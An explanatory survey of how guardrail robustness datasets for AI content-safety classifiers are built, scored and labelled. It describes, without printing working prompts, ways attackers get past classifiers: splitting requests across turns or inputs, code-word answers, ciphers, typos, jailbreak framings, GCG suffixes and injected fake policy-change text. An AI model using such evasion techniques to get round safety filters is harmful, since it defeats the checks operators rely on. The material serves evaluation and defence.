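# Guardrail robustness datasets: how they are built and what they show about the reliability of content-safety classifiers

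## Guardrail classifiers and the datasets that test them

A guardrail classifier is a model that checks the text going into or coming out of an AI system against a safety policy, a set of written rules on which content counts as unsafe. It returns a verdict, usually "safe" or "unsafe" and sometimes the rule that the text breaks, and the surrounding software acts on it. Companies use these classifiers with chatbots and AI agents, in addition to any safety training the main model has had. A guardrail robustness dataset is a labelled set of prompts or conversations used to test whether a classifier still catches harmful requests when they are reworded or disguised, or when they involve a kind of harm new to the classifier. It also tests whether harmless requests still get through.

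Most guardrail classifiers today are large language models (LLMs), usually small ones that a developer has fine-tuned on labelled examples. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) distinguishes them from older content-moderation models in two ways. Moderation models learned from social media posts, while guardrail classifiers are meant for conversations between people and AI. Guardrail classifiers also usually take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can change the rules without building a new model.

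Developers also train the main model itself to decline dangerous requests, but the network that learns to decline them is the same one that writes the answers, and a cleverly written prompt can get around this training. A separate classifier, which writes no answers, can block one that the main model would give. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* lists both among the protections on its Claude Fable 5 model, along with later analysis of misuse patterns, and says that no single one is a perfect defence. Users see a refusal in the main model's own words, whereas after a classifier block the software may show a stock apology or hand the request to another model. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, and a less capable model may answer most of the requests they block.

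### One request, two checks

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America. An input classifier receives the question together with the policy and returns "safe" because the question breaks none of the rules. The question then goes to the main model. If the main model replies that the user should go to a zoo and steal one, an output classifier receives the exchange and returns "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning, and the software withholds the reply. If the user had asked for help with the theft, the input classifier should have stopped the request before it reached the main model.

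Blocking at the input saves the cost of running the main model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, while checking the output may mean holding text back until the check is done. Some products screen only inputs or only outputs. Llama Guard can screen either, with a change of wording in its instructions.

Separate input and output classifiers can miss harm that is clear only when the prompt and answer are read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered fragments of a harmful request across a long, harmless-looking input, or had the main model answer in code words that meant nothing without the question. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt while the main model is still writing. Paid attackers found 13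 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, though two events are too few to estimate the ratio reliably.

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, so the same team at Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front of a stronger one. The cheaper model screens all traffic and sends roughly a tenth of it to the stronger model. A flag at this stage only triggers a second check, so many false alarms are acceptable. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on its gpt-oss-safeguard models describes a similar internal arrangement, in which small, fast classifiers select the content that a slower reasoning model examines.

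A classifier can also be built into the main model. Cunningham and colleagues' final system starts with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and so adds almost no computation. *PGuard* (2026) calls such guardrails native and separate models external. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), notes that native guardrails usually need access to the main model's internals, so a customer who rents a closed model over the internet can't add them. The survey also sorts guardrails by how much text they judge at once: single tokens (word fragments), a whole prompt or response, or an entire session. Session-level checks exist because an attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless.

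### Counting the errors

Wherever the classifier is placed, each verdict on a labelled item is one of four outcomes. The table shows invented counts for a test of 100 unsafe and 100 safe items.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Item is unsafe | Caught (true positive, TP): 80 | Miss (false negative, FN): 20 |
| Item is safe | False alarm (false positive, FP): 10 | Correctly passed (true negative, TN): 90 |

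The usual measures all come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN), or 1 − miss rate | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10 / 100 = 10% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 90 = 88.9% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 84.2% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually unsafe. Most leaderboards rank on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which drops sharply if either is low. F1 is a poor guide to the kind of mistakes a classifier makes. In one of the tests in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares fifteen classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 4 scores an F1 of 0.78 and the much smaller Llama Guard 3 1B scores 0.77. But the larger model misses 16% of unsafe items and raises false alarms on 24% of safe ones, while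 the smaller model misses 27% and raises false alarms on 13%. An operator worried about dangerous content would choose the larger model, and one worried about annoying customers would choose the smaller. Precision and F1 also change with the share of unsafe items in the test, unlike the miss rate and the false alarm rate.

### Getting past the classifier is only part of an attack

Papers on guardrail classifiers often report an "attack success rate", but a success usually doesn't mean that anyone obtained harmful material. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) defines the rate as the share of altered unsafe prompts that the classifier misses. The measurement doesn't involve a main model answering those prompts.

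Wang and colleagues distinguish the pass guardrail rate from the attack success rate. The pass guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the classifier lets through. The attack success rate is the share for which the classifier allows the interaction and the main model produces a response that a judge rates harmful. If an input classifier passes 40 of 100 disguised requests and the main model refuses 30 of those, the pass guardrail rate is 40% and the attack success rate of the whole system is at most 10%.

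*Poly-Guard* (2025) starts from unsafe examples that all five tested classifiers catch in their plain form, and reports the share missed after alteration. This differs from the miss rate on the whole altered set. If a classifier misses 20 of 100 plain requests, and misses those same 20 plus 30 more after rewording, its miss rate on the reworded set is 50%. Counting only the requests it caught at first gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares them across papers will draw a false conclusion.

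When a classifier misses a disguised request, the harm depends on how well the main model answers it, and some disguises make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues used GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, to test two attacks that split up the request and garbled the output. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without the attacks, 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. The researchers therefore count an answer as harmful only if it meets at least half as many points on a marking scheme as an unprotected model's answer. The gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce answer quality less.

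Enciphered requests are a clearer example of the danger, because many general-purpose models can decode them, but Bassani and Sanchez found that guardrail classifiers could not. A miss is most serious when the main model can interpret a request that its guardrail classifier cannot. The miss rate is still a fair measure of the classifier itself, since operators install one for the cases in which the main model fails to refuse.

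### What a robustness dataset adds

An ordinary accuracy test gives the classifier labelled items, most of them plainly worded, and counts the errors. A robustness dataset starts with a plainly worded request, called a seed prompt, and adds variants that keep its meaning. The correct verdict is the same for every variant, so if the classifier's verdict changes from "unsafe" to "safe", the change in wording alone caused the error. Bassani and Sanchez altered 100 unsafe prompts with typing errors, camouflaged keywords, ciphers and veiled expressions, then added attacks that chatbot users and researchers had already devised against main models.

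Rewording old requests cannot show whether a classifier recognises a harm that its makers never thought of. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a classifier that the security company Sangfor deployed in March 2026. From April to June, monitoring found threats that the classifier missed, and the study selected six. Three were unfamiliar in form: rewriting in classical Chinese, role-play, and mathematical notation. The other three were unfamiliar in content, including help with gambling and misinformation about territorial sovereignty. The classifier could miss these even when they were plainly worded, because its training had not covered the subject.

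Safe controls are harmless prompts, often altered in the same ways as the harmful ones. They are easy to leave out, but they can overturn a result. In Bassani and Sanchez's test, typing errors and camouflaged words seemed to have almost no effect on IBM's Granite Guardian models. Without the controls, these models would have looked like the most robust in the study. But they also often flagged safe prompts with the same alterations, apparently because they had learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of danger.

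Guardrails can also wrongly classify unsafe queries as safe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) placed retrieved documents next to the user's query, as many AI products do. Adding harmless Wikipedia text made the guardrails more likely to classify queries as safe, so they raised fewer false alarms on safe queries but missed more unsafe ones. A test with only safe queries would have shown only the improvement.

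### From insult filters to Llama Guard

Researchers were attacking text classifiers this way before chatbots were widely used. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier for offensive language on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where it reached an F1 of about 83%. They then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that the classifier would label safe. In samples of 100 messages, profanity fell from 13% in ordinary offensive messages to none in the adversarial ones, and negation rose from 12% to 23%.

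The original classifier scored zero on the new messages because a message counted only if it fooled that classifier. A better test is a model trained on offensive messages that other workers wrote without having to fool a classifier. It scored 88.0% on messages of the same kind and 41.8% on the adversarial ones. Three rounds of training on adversarial messages raised the adversarial score to 67.6%, while the score on the Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3% to 78.0%.

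Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* from a checklist instead of relying on a crowd. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short cases. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hateful statement, including misspelt ones. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as a statement of love for immigrants. Google Jigsaw's Perspective, a commercial tool, correctly classified 98.6% of explicit expressions of hatred and 74.0% of hateful statements with spaces between letters, but only 3.8% of harmless negations, such as the statement that no member of a group deserves to die. A rival product, SiftNinja, got 96.2% of those negations right but caught only 7.9% of the explicit hatred, because it classified nearly everything as harmless.

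Moderation tools like Perspective were poorly suited to chatbots. Inan and colleagues at Meta argued that none of the available tools distinguished a user's request from an AI's reply, and that all of them enforced a fixed policy, ran only as remote services and used small models. In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, an early LLM-based alternative. It is a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned on a modest dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts with their responses, a quarter of which were held back for evaluation. The dataset covered some harms much more than others, with 3,915 prompts on criminal planning and 89 on suicide and self-harm. The model's instructions contain the policy, and its first output is "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it assigns to that first token serves as a score.

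GuardBench (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) collected 40 datasets, including HateCheck, and compared 13 models. It excluded datasets for jailbreaks (inputs written to get around a model's safeguards) but kept the plain harmful prompts those datasets contained. The largest shared benchmark for guardrail classifiers therefore mostly measured how well they handle content that isn't deliberately disguised. Its leaderboard still ranks models by F1 on this kind of content.

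A year later, the same two researchers filled the gap by testing 15 models on altered prompts. That year, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) also had people attack a guarded model for thousands of hours, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared results on public test prompts with results on newly written ones. *TRACE* (2026) extended testing to the reasoning that models write before they answer. It had 18 classifiers judge prompts, reasoning and final responses.

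### The classifiers in use in late 2026

Comparisons from the second half of 2026 give a fair idea of which model families are current. PGuard and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), both from November, use Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as a point of comparison, and so does HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Artificial Analysis tests a wider range of models in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of them.

| Family | Developer | Version in recent comparisons | Policy in normal use |
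|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Gen and Stream, up to 8B parameters | Built in |
| Llama Guard | Meta | Llama Guard 4, 12B | Built in, adjustable |
| Nemotron Content Safety | NVIDIA | 3.5, 4B | Built in |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7B | Built in |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20B and 120B | Operator supplies it |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 4.1, 8B | Operator supplies criteria |
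| ShieldGemma | Google | 9B | Operator supplies a guideline |

Older models are still used and still included in comparisons. Bassani and Sanchez found that Llama Guard models made up 87% of guardrail downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in February 2025. Llama Guard 3 still appears alongside its successor in HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Model families differ in scope. *Opir* (2026) notes that Granite Guardian also checks whether an answer is grounded in the documents that a system retrieved for it.

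Outside these open models, *BELLS-O* (2026) includes hosted services such as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety and Lakera Guard, and OpenAI offers its own moderation service. Anthropic builds classifiers for its own models. Supplying a written policy at run time is convenient, but OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone.

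## Setting the rules, collecting prompts and labelling them

A test set needs a written policy as much as a classifier does, because a prompt is unsafe only under some set of rules. Builders usually write the policy first, then collect prompts and label each one against the policy. Several odd results in published comparisons come from one of these steps rather than from disguised requests.

### Two policies, two labels

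Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ginger tea helps with nausea. An operator that bans all medical advice would label the request "unsafe". *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare startup that wants to allow general wellness explanations but refuse diagnoses, and under that policy the request is "safe". Both policies are reasonable, but a classifier that has learned the first will raise a false alarm on a test built for the second.

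Policies also differ on what the classifier should judge. The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, looks for requests for harmful help. A user who swears at the chatbot isn't requesting anything, so the classifier gives the message a score near zero. That score would count as a miss on a dataset of toxic language, so Astroware left a multilingual toxicity benchmark out of its tests.

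Alibaba's Qwen3Guard shows how much the choice of policy can change a score. It has a third verdict, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. Strict mode counts this content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 8B model has an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a set of real chatbot queries. On NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, strict mode scores higher, at 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode. Since the model is the same in all four runs, much of its trouble with ToxicChat comes from a difference in policy.

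Rankings depend on this too. Over seven English prompt sets, Qwen3Guard's 8B model averages 86.2 in strict mode and 86.3 in loose mode, but Alibaba's headline average is 90.0 because it takes the better mode for each set. Astroware compares its smallest model, which scores 90.9, with the strict figure, giving it a lead of 4.7 points. Against Alibaba's headline average, the lead would be 0.9. The headline average makes Qwen3Guard look better than it is, because the mode for each set is chosen using the test scores. But the strict figure is probably too low for an operator who picks the mode that fits their policy.

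Categories of harm are even harder to match across datasets. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) merges nine safety datasets, which meant deciding, for instance, that "violence and physical harm" in one matches "violence, aiding and abetting" in another. Some safety datasets have no categories. *AEGIS* (2024), by NVIDIA researchers, compares Llama Guard's categories with those of another test set. Prompts about scams mostly fell under criminal planning, but so did some prompts from other harm areas.

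Many comparisons therefore drop the categories and score only "safe" or "unsafe". This lets them put many classifiers in one table, but it gives full credit to a classifier that flags a prompt for the wrong reason. It also doesn't resolve the ginger tea example, because the two operators disagree about the binary label itself.

Giving each classifier the dataset's own policy to read is only a partial remedy. In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma overfit the policies in their training data and so adapt poorly to new domains.

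Systems that do follow the supplied text perform differently depending on which text they get. CourtGuard, built by Suleymanov and colleagues, has language models argue over whether a response breaks retrieved passages of a policy. One version judged 84.0% of items in the JailJudge dataset correctly with the safety policy of MLCommons, an industry consortium, and 88.7% when the researchers added OpenAI's usage policies and kept the same underlying model. A dataset should therefore come with the exact policy its annotators used, but many users of public datasets never see one.

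### Four ways to get prompts

The most realistic prompts come from actual users. ToxicChat draws on more than 10,000 prompts that people typed into a public demo of the open-source chatbot Vicuna, according to *RSafe* (2025). Lin and colleagues found that models trained on earlier toxicity datasets, mostly from social media, did poorly on these prompts.

Harmful messages are rare in real traffic. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in its collection of chatbot conversations, compared with 3.08% and 6.05% in two older collections. At 2.9%, a team would need to go through about 34,000 messages to find 1,000 harmful ones. An automatic filter could find them with less work, but the test set would then leave out the harmful messages that filters miss, which are the most important ones to include in a robustness test. Real traffic also covers only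 what users happened to ask, so some kinds of harm rarely appear. For example, few people who try a chatbot demo ask for help with insider trading.

Experts can write prompts for exactly the harms they care about. *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) has 100 English prompts in five harm areas, all of them clearly dangerous. A set this small takes little compute to run and is easy to check by hand. In AEGIS, the original Llama Guard let through as many as 25% of the prompts on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

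SimpleSafetyTests contains no safe prompts, so a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score. Precision is always 100%, which inflates F1. The Qwen3Guard report gives Google's ShieldGemma 27B an F1 of 84.4 on SimpleSafetyTests, which corresponds to missing 27 of the 100 prompts, even though they are clearly harmful. Most of the other classifiers in that comparison score 98 or above, so the set can't rank the good classifiers, though it can still identify a bad one.

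Language models can write thousands of prompts for any rule, including rules that no user has broken yet. But safety-trained models often refuse to write harmful text, so Alibaba used models without safety training to produce the unsafe responses in Qwen3Guard's training data. Refusals can also end up in the dataset. While Astroware was translating its training prompts, one model refused in Swahili, and a filter that checked for English keywords let the refusal through as a harmless prompt.

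Generated prompts also tend to be tidy and alike. Astroware warns that this inflates accuracy, because real users write less neatly. To address this, *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) had four computer science students check every set of related prompts. They judged whether the wording sounded human and whether the benign prompt and the malicious one matched their labels. This checking is slow and removes part of the cost advantage of generating prompts.

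The last option is to merge older datasets, which is quick and gives broad coverage. *SafeRBench* (2025) started with 24,750 harmful queries from public sources and kept 1,128, balanced across six categories and several levels of risk. The prompts are still public, so a classifier may have trained on them. Merged sets also keep the labels of their sources, which were assigned under different policies, so two nearly identical prompts can have opposite labels, and no classifier can get both right.

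### GuardSet-X, a dataset generated from policy documents

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) almost entirely automated the process of turning policy into labelled examples for *GuardSet-X*. The dataset is also called Poly-Guard and *PolyGuard*, its title at the NeurIPS conference. It is separate from the multilingual PolyGuard, a family of classifiers with a test set in 17 languages.

An AI agent collected more than 150 policy documents from the web. Language models then split the documents into single-action rules, merged duplicates and grouped the rules by type of risk. The paper reports more than 400 risk categories, 1,000 rules and 100,000 examples, but its tables for the eight domains add up to 504 categories, 3,061 rules and 142,601 examples.

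| Domain | Where the rules come from | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Six platforms | 695 | 84,412 |
| Human resources | Ten technology companies | 233 | 13,828 |
| Finance | Five financial and research bodies | 706 | 12,854 |
| Education | Nine education organisations | 150 | 9,270 |
| General regulation | EU AI Act and GDPR | 153 | 8,600 |
| Cybersecurity | Security frameworks and OpenAI's usage policy | 685 | 8,189 |
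| Law | Seven bar associations and court bodies | 200 | 3,658 |
| Code generation | Lists of software weaknesses and bias scenarios | 239 | 1,790 |

Social media makes up 59% of the examples, so results by domain are more useful than an overall average. "Policy" also has a loose meaning in some rows. In cybersecurity, 631 of the 685 rules come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hacking techniques. In code generation, 204 of the 239 rules pair one of 12 settings, such as hiring or credit, with one of 17 attributes on which code might discriminate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

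For each rule, models with little or no safety training wrote requests or posts that break it. Models were then told to make the intent harmless with a minimal edit, which produced a safe control on the same topic. For finance and law, a model instead wrote five malicious and five benign requests per rule, then reworded the malicious ones to sound well-meaning, and the test uses only the reworded versions. To get conversations, the team had OpenAI's o4-mini answer the requests and discarded the refusals, which left 5,794 conversations from 7,060 finance requests.

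Each label follows from the instruction that produced the example, so an example is labelled "unsafe" if the instruction asked for a violation. The construction steps in the paper include no human review of these labels, and they can easily be wrong. A model told to make a request sound well-meaning may soften it until it no longer breaks the rule, and a minimal edit meant to make a request safe may leave the harm in place. Dropping refusals removes failed answers but doesn't catch either of these errors.

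### How 19 classifiers did on GuardSet-X

Scores varied widely by domain. In finance, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B reached an F1 of 90.4, while Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and OpenAI's text moderation service both scored zero. The zeros mostly reflect which harms the services' policies cover. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes OpenAI's moderation categories as covering subjects such as hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and doesn't list financial misconduct. A bank should not rely on such a service to catch money laundering, but the zero is weak evidence of how well the service recognises the harms it was built for.

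Newer versions of Llama Guard did better on some rules and worse on others. Average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. The score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. On the EU AI Act, Llama Guard 2 scored 47.8 and Llama Guard 4 scored only 5.3.

Kang and colleagues also conclude that bigger classifiers aren't always better, partly because Llama Guard 3 1B beat the 8B version, with an average F1 of 0.485 against 0.423. This is weak evidence because the 1B model did about as well as random guessing. Its F1 and recall are both close to 50% in every domain, which implies a precision of about 50%, and half the test items are unsafe. The 8B model scores lower in some domains because it flags very little there, which lowers F1 more than guessing does.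 The 1B model reached an F1 of 0.77 in HiveTraceGuard-Pro's test, so either GuardSet-X is far outside the model's policy or something went wrong in the set-up.

Misses were more common than false alarms. In social media, the 19 classifiers had an average precision of 0.701 and an average recall of 0.479, so on average they missed about half of the items labelled "unsafe", though some of those items may have been mislabelled. For code, 12 of 14 classifiers did better on conversations than on single requests, as did 13 of 14 for cybersecurity, probably because an answer makes the purpose of a vague question clearer.

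The team also attached text meant to mislead the classifiers to unsafe items, such as an announcement of a policy change or an unrelated puzzle, and used feedback from the classifiers to improve the attacks. They tested this on items that five of the strongest classifiers had all caught in plain form. Granite Guardian 5B missed 92.8% of these items once the text was added, and WildGuard missed 19.8%. WildGuard may have missed fewer partly because it flags more content in general. Its F1 and recall on messaging platforms imply that it flagged roughly four in ten safe items, compared with about a quarter for the other four. The test didn't include safe items with the same misleading text, so it's hard to know how much of WildGuard's lead comes from recognising harm.

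### Labelling the right thing

A harmful prompt often gets a harmless answer, so prompts and answers need separate labels. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven models. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 1,535 of the 41,944 answers, or 3.7%, were harmful. Only 18 prompts got harmful answers from all seven models. In GuardSet-X's conversations in finance and law, too, an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.

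Researchers sometimes test prompt classifiers on datasets labelled for responses. BeaverTails is one such dataset, with more than 300,000 examples in 14 harm categories according to *DynaGuard* (2025). *HoloAegis* (2026) measured the effect using AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random unsafe item above a random safe one. Average AUC was slightly lower on prompts (0.885) than on responses (0.899). The gap was larger for illegal acts (0.798 against 0.834), because the harm there is often in the response. WildGuardTest avoids the problem by labelling prompt harm, response harm and refusal separately.

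### Measuring whether annotators agree

Reasonable people also disagree about labels, so builders have two or more annotators label some of the same prompts and report how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading if nearly all prompts have the same label, because annotators who barely read the prompts would still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

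Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each labelled the same share of prompts "unsafe" as they actually did, but picked those prompts at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table shows two invented cases with 200 prompts each.

| | Each marks 50% unsafe | Each marks 90% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "unsafe" | 85 | 165 |
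| Both choose "safe" | 85 | 5 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% |
| Kappa | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17 |

The low figure in the second case reflects a real problem, because the annotators each mark 20 prompts as safe but agree on only 5. The dataset could still be used to measure the miss rate fairly well, but its safe labels are too unreliable for measuring false alarms.

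Some researchers consider kappa unsuitable for lopsided data. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, which had two people and a language model judge 1,050 exchanges, favours Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at 50% whenever there are two labels. By that measure, both columns of the table would score 0.70. This keeps a dataset from scoring poorly merely because harmful answers are rare, but it would also hide the problem with the safe prompts in the second column. If a dataset's builders publish the underlying counts, readers can calculate both versions of kappa.

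### How many labels are wrong

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the popular dataset behind the WildGuard classifier. Annotators wrote down what they thought the user wanted, then judged the harm. The new labels matched the originals for 72% of prompts.

The team deliberately chose uncertain cases, prompts for which a group of classifiers predicted a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, so the 28% mismatch rate does not apply to WildGuardMix as a whole. Where several people labelled the same prompt, their agreement was only 0.55 (kappa), so some of the mismatches probably reflect ambiguity that relabelling would not remove. The mismatches were concentrated among adversarial prompts, which is more worrying for robustness testing because these disguised requests are the core of a robustness dataset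 and their labels seem to be the least reliable.

Astroware reviewed 1,420 of its own classifier's apparent errors on English benchmarks and judged that the benchmark label was wrong in 731 of them (51.5%). One was a request for a joke about men, which a benchmark had labelled harmful. The labels were wrong for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

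The corrected miss rate deserves little weight, although some of those benchmark labels do look silly. Astroware judged its own model's errors against its own policy, so a label that was right under the benchmark's policy could count as wrong. It also reviewed only the cases where the model and the benchmark disagreed, so it never checked harmful prompts that both had wrongly labelled safe. This kind of review can lower a model's error count but can hardly ever raise it.

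Astroware found that too much benchmark content is labelled harmful, but Suleymanov and colleagues, who developed CourtGuard, highlighted harmful content that is labelled safe. In JailJudge, for example, a response recommending cinnamon and raw eggs as a diabetes treatment had the label "safe", although they argue that it breaks the MLCommons policy. Both teams could be right, since they examined different datasets. But each team's corrections favour its own system, which is a good reason to have outsiders audit the labels.

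A full review can also find very few errors. Five reviewers from the team behind *ATBench* (2026), a test set of 1,000 recorded sequences of actions by AI agents, checked every label before release and changed five safe-or-unsafe verdicts. Agents' actions may be easier to judge than disguised prompts, and automatic filters had already removed many errors. The reviewers were also checking existing labels, which people tend to accept. Ferrao's annotators had to reach their own verdicts, which is a harder test.

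### Labels from language models

Human labelling is slow, and Suleymanov and colleagues point out that it makes people read toxic and traumatic material. Many dataset builders now leave most of the labelling to language models. Alibaba labelled Qwen3Guard's training data by a vote among several Qwen models, guided by a small set of human labels. The labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. This is accurate enough for much of the training data, but in a test set, errors on that scale could exceed the gap between the leading classifiers.

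Some datasets now use language models as annotators. *Omni-UBench* (2026) used four, including Alibaba's Qwen-Max, to relabel existing datasets, and called them "expert annotators". For some images and recordings, these models were given a caption or transcript written by another model, so their labels could not reflect anything it left out. Using a Qwen model to label the test may also inflate the scores of classifiers built on Qwen, because they may make the same mistakes and have them marked as correct.

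Human checks help if they cover the right items. *Protect* (2025) let a model change labels in both directions and audited samples of its proposals. Astroware used a model to check whether translated prompts had kept their harmful intent, and tried it on Amharic first. The model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so Astroware turned off the check for several African languages.

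For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, three models labelled every conversation, and a label was accepted only if all three agreed on both the verdict and the category. They agreed on 20,133 items, and human annotators reviewed the disputed ones. This is a sensible use of annotators' time, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and no person would see it. If annotators also reviewed a random sample of the unanimous cases, their labels would give an estimate of how often that happens.

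## Rewriting harmful prompts and adding harmless ones

A variant inherits the label of its seed prompt, but rewriting often changes what the prompt asks for, which makes the label incorrect. Safe controls are also easy to get wrong.

### Six ways to alter a prompt

| Alteration | What changes | Weakness it probes | Usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface changes | Spelling, spacing, characters or encoding | Reliance on the normal spelling of key words | A script |
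| Indirect wording | Hints, euphemisms or metaphors replace plain terms | Reliance on explicit vocabulary | People, sometimes a language model |
| Framing | A role, profession or story surrounds the request | Judging the setting instead of the request | Chatbot users, whose prompts researchers collect |
| Change of language | The language of the request | Thin training data outside English | A translation model |
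| Several turns | The request arrives in pieces | Judging each message alone | Language models or human testers |
| Searched text | A program adds text that changes the verdict | Quirks of one particular classifier | An optimisation program |

Surface changes to prompts, such as typing errors, are easy to script. Bassani and Sanchez used a program to find the keywords in each prompt and add typing errors only to those, choosing wrong letters from neighbouring keys to make the errors realistic. They point out that cleaning up the input may remove some of these errors, so testing the classifier alone can overstate the risk to a product that corrects spelling first.

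Most framings come from people who tried to get round a chatbot's safety training and shared what worked. Bassani and Sanchez put each of their 100 seed prompts into 84 reusable framings from a published collection, producing 8,400 harmful variants. These variants are far from independent, because a classifier that has learned to recognise one framing will catch all 100 prompts inside it.

A classifier may misjudge a translated prompt because it handles that language poorly or because the prompt is vague enough to be hard in any language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) includes a five-point scale for how harmful an English prompt looks from its wording alone, which can help separate these two causes.

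Spreading a request over several turns makes labelling harder. Some conversations in *Poly-Guard*, the paper behind GuardSet-X, reveal the user's intent gradually, so the "unsafe" label applies to the conversation as a whole. If a dataset builder copied that label onto every message, a classifier that correctly passed a harmless opening question would be counted as missing an unsafe message.

Text found by automated search often looks like gibberish. One well-known method, GCG, tries different strings at the end of a prompt and keeps those that push the model towards the output the attacker wants. It uses the model's internal gradients, so it needs a copy of the model. The resulting string is tailored to that model and may not work on another. To address this, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) kept only alterations that fooled three different models when they built *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark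 of altered texts for general language tasks.

### Does the variant still ask for the same thing?

Framings and searched text usually add to the original request without changing it, so its meaning tends to survive. *Overflip* (2026) describes a repetition attack that also preserves the meaning, because the model behind the guardrail still receives the full instructions. Rewording and translation replace the request's words, so they can easily lose what made it harmful.

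*DARWIN* (2026) uses GPT-4o to check that each rewritten prompt keeps the original's intent. The model compares the requested action, the intended outcome and any essential targets or limits. Sharing a topic isn't enough. For example, a request for help preventing a crime fails as a rewrite of a request for help committing it. Variants also fail if they are ambiguous or keep only part of the intent.

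Strictness makes sense here because every failed variant left in the dataset distorts the score. Suppose a tool rewrites 100 harmful prompts and 20 of them come out harmless. A classifier catches 72 of the 80 that are still harmful and correctly passes the other 20. Its true miss rate is 8 / 80 = 10%, but labeling all 100 prompts as unsafe would raise the measured rate to 28 / 100 = 28%.

Older research on altered texts suggests that losing only 20% would be a good result. Wang and colleagues applied 14 alteration methods for Adversarial GLUE, and at least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the altered texts. The figure is probably so low partly because the team selected texts that models appeared to misclassify. If an alteration changes a text's meaning, a model will very likely give the right label for the new meaning and be counted as wrong, so this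 selection also favors texts whose original label no longer applies.

Other studies found smaller but still large losses. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 adults judged whether texts were positive or negative. They gave the expected answer for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered versions. The problem also occurs when people alter texts by hand. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers replaced words to change a classifier's prediction. When they succeeded, other readers saw the intended sentiment in only 58% of the texts.

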